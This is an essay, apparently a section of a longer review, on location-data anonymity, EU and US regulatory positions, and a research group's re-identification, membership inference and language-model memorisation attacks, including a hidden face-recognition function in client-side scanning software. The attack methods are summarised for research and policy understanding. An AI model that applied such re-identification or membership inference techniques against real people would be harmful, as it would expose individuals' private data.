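A group of technologists and location privacy researchers told the Ninth Circuit that the trial judge had been wrong to call the scooter data anonymous. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic filed their brief (Albert, 2021, *Clinic Files Technologists' Brief in Ninth Circuit Scooter Privacy Case*). The court still upheld the dismissal in 2022, partly because riders had voluntarily given their locations to the scooter companies. Law Commentary (2024) quotes Judge Hurwitz's view that the data was "far afield from the dragnet continuous monitoring of an identified individual's movements". The absence of names mattered a good deal to these judges, though it would have mattered much less under the Working Party's tests.

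### Looser wording in public

A consumer protection agency can also use uniqueness as evidence that a company's claim of anonymity is false. In *Location, health, and other sensitive information*, a post on the business blog of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Cohen (2022) warned companies that calling data anonymous can be an illegal deception if it isn't true. Kristin Cohen, a senior official in the agency's privacy division, cited the phone study, in which researchers had shown that "in some instances" they could "uniquely identify 95% of a dataset of 1.5 million individuals" with four points.

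"Dataset" is more exact than the Working Party's "population". But the sentence follows a statement that anonymised data "can often be re-identified", so a reader will take 95% for the success rate of an attack. The hedge doesn't prevent this, because it qualifies how many datasets behave this way and leaves unclear what happened to the 95%. The difference between isolating people and re-identifying them matters less for Cohen's purpose than it did in Los Angeles. A company that tells customers their location data are anonymous is making a strong promise, and a file in which four points isolate nearly everybody is good evidence against it.

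The post warned companies but had no legal force of its own. According to Common Dreams, *Wired* reported in March 2025 that the FTC, under new leadership, had taken down four years' worth of its business guidance posts.

People quoting the 99.98% figure dropped more of its conditions than people quoting the 95% figure did. In 2022 *Last Week Tonight*, John Oliver's comedy news programme, used it in an episode on data brokers, the companies that collect and sell information about people. De Montjoye's group, which has called itself the AI Security and Privacy Lab since November 2025, noted the appearance on its news page and described the statistic as the share of Americans who "can be correctly identified in any dataset" from fifteen demographic attributes.

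In the paper's abstract, the researchers had already restated an estimate of uniqueness in Massachusetts as a claim that Americans "would be correctly re-identified", and in the news item "would be" became "can be". By then, the model's estimate read like a description of something people already do. Since the researchers were the first to loosen the claim, a comedy programme can hardly be blamed for not correcting it.

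Data brokers, at least, come close to the attacker that the figure requires. Cohen mentions one that boasted to its shareholders that it had 3,000 pieces of data on nearly every consumer in the United States, so a customer of such a firm might well know fifteen attributes of a target.

### From datasets to AI models

In 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) keeps the three tests from 2014 but gives them different weight. A model usually contains numerical parameters that reflect patterns in the training data, rather than records that anyone could isolate or link, so the Board was more concerned with what people could infer or extract from the model.

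The Board supported the point about inference with a footnote listing eleven works, including a 2024 paper from de Montjoye's group on correlation inference attacks, which are attempts to learn from a model how the attributes in its training data are related. The lab announced the citation on its news page. The citation is modest, because the paper is one of several supporting a general statement, and the same list includes a paper in which other researchers argue that membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on someone's data. The AI Security and Privacy Lab also reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites its work on finding the most vulnerable records in synthetic data.

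Uniqueness still has a small part in the 2024 opinion, where the Board named the uniqueness of training records as one factor that can make people identifiable from a model. The Board also set a demanding standard, under which the likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model must be insignificant "for any data subject". A low average risk can't meet that standard if a few unusual people remain exposed. Vanessa Teague made the same objection to relying on averages in the scaling law.

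Companies can support a claim of anonymity by testing their models against known attacks, but the Board warned that passing such a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. A research group that finds a new attack can therefore reopen the question of whether a model is anonymous.

### Identifiable to whom?

The Article 29 Working Party took a strict view of shared data in its 2014 opinion. Under that view, if an organisation collects people's journeys, removes the names and passes the individual journeys on, the data remain personal "for any party" as long as anybody still has the raw records, even if the recipient could never work out who the travellers were.

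The EU Court of Justice rejected that as a general rule in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told people that Deloitte might receive their data.

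The judges held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. They are personal for a recipient only if it has means it could reasonably use to identify the people. The agency held the key, so the comments were personal data for it all along. The judges agreed with the Supervisor that the agency's duty to tell people about the recipients depended on its own position when it collected the comments.

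The ruling makes the uniqueness argument harder to use on its own. A dataset's unicity for four points is the same whoever holds the file, but recipients differ in what else they know. Suppose a bank sends card records without names to two firms. The first is the retailer with a loyalty programme that de Montjoye and Pentland described. It can probably match many of the records to its own customers, so the records are personal data for that firm. The second is a consultancy that knows nothing about anybody's shopping, so data protection law may not cover the same records in its hands. The ruling matters less when an organisation publishes a dataset, because the recipients then include anyone who knows the points needed to identify a person.

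In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a version of this to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person with the means it was reasonably likely to use, and it would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The change needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

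Under the proposed wording, a firm that held millions of distinctive traces but had nothing to match them with could argue that the GDPR did not apply to it, even if the next buyer could link many of them to names. To rebut this, a regulator would have to show what the firm itself knew or could reasonably find out, and a unicity figure alone would not be enough.

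## Where did the group's researchers take this work?

De Montjoye's students and postdocs increasingly moved from counting unique records to building attacks and checking each guess against the truth. An attack's success rate directly measures how often the guesses are correct, at least for the kind of attacker the researchers assumed. Researchers can also use attacks to test things that contain no individual records to count, such as published statistics, synthetic data and language models.

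*Anonymization* (Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field by de Montjoye and four former members of the group, connects the two methods. It describes uniqueness as the property that makes it possible to link a record to a person, and sorts attacks by how far the attacker's information may differ from the record. Exact matching requires identical values, robust matching tolerates errors and noise, and profiling works even if the attacker's information is from a different year.

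### Recognising people by their habits

Critics of the four-points studies had objected that attackers rarely know exact points from the period a dataset covers. Profiling avoids this problem because it relies on people's habits, which change more slowly than their whereabouts.

*Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* (Creţu, Monti and colleagues, 2022) tests re-identification on the call and text records of 43,606 phone subscribers. The attacker has fifteen weeks of everyone's records, with codes instead of names, and one later week of records about a known target. The codes in that later week are new, so the attacker can't look for the same contacts. A neural network turns each person's week into a list of numbers summarising habits such as how many people they call and how long they leave between calls. Ana-Maria Creţu and her colleagues trained the network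 to produce similar lists for different weeks of the same person's records and different lists for different people. The attacker picks the subscriber whose list is closest to the target's.

The new attack identified the right person 52% of the time when the attacker had the interactions of both the target and the target's contacts, compared with 0.3% for the best earlier method. After 20 weeks, it still identified 24% of people. It was less accurate in weeks with a national holiday, which suggests that it recognises people's routines.

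Few attackers have records of what a target's contacts do, although a phone company does and an intelligence agency might. An attacker with only the target's own call log would identify the target 15% of the time, or 6% after 20 weeks. Even 6% is far better than a random guess among 43,606 people. The researchers also tested Bluetooth records of which students had been near each other, similar to the data that Covid contact tracing apps collected. They identified 26% of people from their direct contacts alone, but among only 587 students.

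Tournier and de Montjoye (2022), in *Expanding the attack surface*, did the same with locations. They used ten weeks of phone records on half a million people, and gave the attacker the target's records from the following five weeks. The attack identified the right person 79% of the time, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point for each week between the two periods. Shifting every location at random, by 600 metres on average, lowered accuracy only to 71%.

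The program also estimated how likely each match was to be correct. Of the matches it rated above 95%, slightly less than 5% were wrong, so an attacker would know which matches to trust.

But the attacker needs far more information than the four points used in the 2013 study. People in this dataset left about 51 points a week, so five weeks provide roughly 250. A colleague who has seen Alice twice can't use this attack, but a company whose app has followed her phone for a month might. The attacker's information also came from the same kind of phone records as the dataset, so the attack avoided the mismatches that had made it hard to match phone records with social network data. The 2022 studies therefore answer the objection about timing better than the one about mismatched sources.

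Creţu finished her doctorate in 2023. According to her website, she is now a postdoctoral researcher at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, where she works on image generators, synthetic data and software that scans images on people's devices.

### Noisy answers and mistaken guarantees

Instead of releasing records, an organisation can let analysts ask only for totals, but totals can still reveal facts about individuals. If one query returns 12 employees with diabetes, and another returns 11 when it leaves out the finance director, then the finance director has diabetes. Query systems therefore often add random noise to their answers. If the noise changed each time, an analyst could remove most of it by repeating a question and averaging the answers. Diffix, a commercial system from Aircloak, used "sticky" noise, which stayed the same when somebody repeated a question.

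In 2019 Andrea Gadotti, Florimond Houssiau, Luc Rocher and two colleagues showed that Diffix's noise leaked information. The noise depended partly on which people a question covered, so an attacker could compare the answers to carefully chosen questions and work out whether a particular person was among those people. The AI Security and Privacy Lab describes the attack as inferring private information "with high accuracy". Gadotti and colleagues still agreed with Diffix's creators that practical anonymisation needed to be re-examined.

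Gadotti later led the team that wrote the 2024 review. They argue that organisations should move from releasing individual records to releasing aggregate data, a term they use broadly for statistics, trained models and synthetic data. In the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the review, which gives Gadotti's affiliation as Imperial College London, Gadotti said there was "no reason to believe" that disguising individual records would ever protect modern, detailed data while keeping it useful. This is a strong prediction, since it covers methods that haven't been invented yet. The team is more cautious about aggregate data, which they say can offer a better compromise between privacy and usefulness but isn't automatically safe. They recommend combining mathematical guarantees with tests against actual attacks.

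A dispute with Google shows why a privacy guarantee needs checking. In 2019 Google and academic researchers used data from 300 million Google Maps users to count how many people travelled between each pair of areas each week. They removed counts below 100 and protected the rest with differential privacy, which adds enough noise to make the published result almost equally likely whether or not the data include a given contribution. The parameter ε limits how much the two probabilities may differ, so a smaller ε gives more protection.

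The authors claimed that the data would improve an attacker's certainty about whether somebody was in the dataset by at most about 16% over a random guess. They had set ε to 0.66. For an attacker who starts with even odds, the highest possible certainty is then

e<sup>ε</sup> / (1 + e<sup>ε</sup>) = e<sup>0.66</sup> / (1 + e<sup>0.66</sup>) ≈ 0.66

which is 16 percentage points above 50%.

In *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice*, Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022) pointed out that this limit holds only for people who contribute a single trip. Each further trip between a different pair of places can add 0.66 to ε. With ten such trips, the formula allows a certainty of 99.9%.

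They checked this with a membership inference attack, an attempt to tell whether a given person's data went into a result. They applied Google's procedure to trips from a phone dataset and assumed, as the original authors had, that the attacker knew everyone else's records. The attack was right 70.5% of the time for a person with three different trips. For one of the authors, who had made 32 different trips in a week, it was right 95.4% of the time.

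In *Reply to: On the difficulty of achieving differential privacy in practice*, Google's researchers and their co-authors (Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues, 2022) conceded that the 16% limit covers only whether somebody made one particular trip in one particular week, not the whole dataset, and wrote that they should have been more specific. They added that their areas measured about 1.3 square kilometres, so some of the author's 32 trips would probably have counted as the same one. They also called an attacker who knows everyone else's data unrealistic, and maintained that the data were "anonymous for all practical purposes".

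Houssiau and colleagues had already acknowledged that such an attacker was probably unrealistic when trusted researchers receive the data. But Google's 16% guarantee was about this attacker, and it was wrong for most users. Neither side showed that a realistic attacker could learn anything about a Google Maps user.

People had found the flaws in Diffix and in Google's claim by studying each system closely. With QuerySnout (2022), Creţu, Houssiau and two colleagues tried to automate that work for query systems. The program uses evolutionary search, which generates sets of questions, measures how well the answers reveal something hidden about a person, and varies the most successful sets to find better ones. A system's owner could use it to look for weaknesses before an attacker does. In 2024, Bozhidar Stevanoski, a doctoral student in the group, developed a faster successor, QueryCheetah,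 with Creţu and de Montjoye. The 2024 review lists Houssiau at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

### Image scanning and other algorithms

Some of the group's work concerns data that nobody releases. Client-side scanning software checks the images on a person's phone against a list of known illegal ones, so that a service can detect them even if it encrypts messages. Shubham Jain's doctoral thesis, *Perceptual hashing-based client-side scanning* (2023), showed that whoever supplies the software could hide a second function in it that recognises a chosen person's face. Such software could turn billions of phones into tools for locating people, though Jain did not show that any company or government had done this. Jain also found the software unreliable at detecting illegal images.

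Security and privacy researchers cited the face recognition result in an open letter about Britain's Online Safety Bill. Jain has since moved to industry. In an undated online profile, Jain describes leading machine learning development at Sense Street, a company that extracts information from conversations.

Rocher, who built the group's models of how likely a match is to be correct, has been an associate professor at the Oxford Internet Institute since July 2025. According to the institute's profile, they lead its Synthetic Society Lab, which works to make technology accountable to the public. Rocher still studies privacy technologies, as well as the algorithms that set online prices, recommend posts on social media and support decisions in public services. They also run the Observatory of Anonymity, a website that covers 89 countries and shows visitors which facts about them make them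 easier to re-identify.

### Unusual records and memorised text

Synthetic data are artificial records made by a generator, a program that learns the patterns in real records and produces new ones with similar statistics. No synthetic record belongs to a real person, so a unicity count would be a poor measure of the privacy risk. But a generator can memorise some people's records, and its output may then reveal that those people were in the training data.

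Researchers test for this by training many generators, half with a certain person's record and half without it. An attack is then used to infer from the synthetic data whether its generator was trained with the record. The attack's score, called the AUC, is the chance that it ranks a dataset from a generator trained with the record above one from a generator trained without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

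Testing every record this way takes a lot of computation. In 2023 Matthieu Meeus, who was still a doctoral student in the lab in mid-2026 according to its team page, and three colleagues proposed the Achilles score. It ranks records by how far they lie from their nearest neighbours, so researchers can test only the most isolated ones. This extends the uniqueness argument to synthetic data, because a person whose record is unlike any other may affect the generator in a way nobody else would have.

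Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, used a sample of American census records in which only one person's country of birth was given as "Holland-Netherlands". That value appeared in the synthetic data 92% of the time when the generator was trained on data including that person, and never when the person was left out. If half the generators had been trained on the record, somebody who only checked for that value could tell which ones with 96% accuracy.

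Companies often check synthetic data with a simpler measure, the distance to the closest record (DCR). The data pass if they are no closer to the training records than a separate set of real records is. Every dataset from this generator passed, because one revealing value hardly changes the distance between records with fifteen attributes. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) criticises the measure for averaging over people when privacy should protect each of them. It also points out that DCR can exaggerate the risk, since synthetic records may be close to real ones simply because many real people are alike.

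Being unusual is only weakly linked to being exposed, however. Yao and colleagues also attacked all 1,000 records in one training set, using a different generator. The AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 records and at least 0.6 for 200. With fifteen attributes each, nearly all the records were probably unique, yet for 800 of them the attack did little or no better than guessing. Selecting records by Achilles score found exposed people more often than random selection would have, but the researchers took only the 100 highest-scoring records, so they missed at least half of the 200.

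These attacks assume an attacker who has similar data and can train 1,000 generators for practice, and an AUC of 0.6 is only slightly better than guessing. The results are therefore stronger evidence that DCR doesn't prove safety than that ordinary attackers could find 200 people.

Whether a language model memorises a passage depends heavily on how often the passage appears in its training data. Meeus, Igor Shilov and two colleagues used this in 2024 to create copyright traps, invented passages that an author hides in a work many times so that a model trained on it can memorise them. If a model later predicts such a passage unusually well, its developer probably trained it on the work. The passage has to be unique to the work, or the model could have learned it elsewhere.

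Such tests are easy to get wrong. In a review that won a best paper award in 2025, Meeus, Shilov, Jain and their co-authors criticised how researchers had evaluated membership inference attacks on language models. Many had compared texts from a model's training data with texts written later, which an attack could tell apart by date or topic even if the model had memorised nothing. A fair test needs two groups of texts that differ only in whether the model was trained on them.

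The Computational Privacy Group renamed itself the AI Security and Privacy Lab in 2025, citing its growing focus on the risks of modern AI systems. It now also studies attacks on AI agents, which can use outside tools and data.

The group continued its work on memorisation with a paper by Meeus, Shilov and de Montjoye in *Nature Communications* in January 2026. Developers commonly remove exact duplicates from training data to stop models memorising them. Ntumba (2026) reports in an Imperial news item, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, that this isn't enough, because models also memorise text that is repeated with slight differences. A copy with 10% of its content changed contributed 60% to 80% as much to memorisation as an exact copy. In real training data, passages with 1,000 exact copies also had more than 20,000 near-copies.

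Near-copies of a text in a language model's training data make the model more likely to memorise it. The uniqueness argument would suggest the opposite, since a person in a table is harder to pick out when others look similar. A confidential paragraph that colleagues have reworded many times may therefore be at greater risk than a letter that appears only once, which may be easy to recognise but barely memorised.
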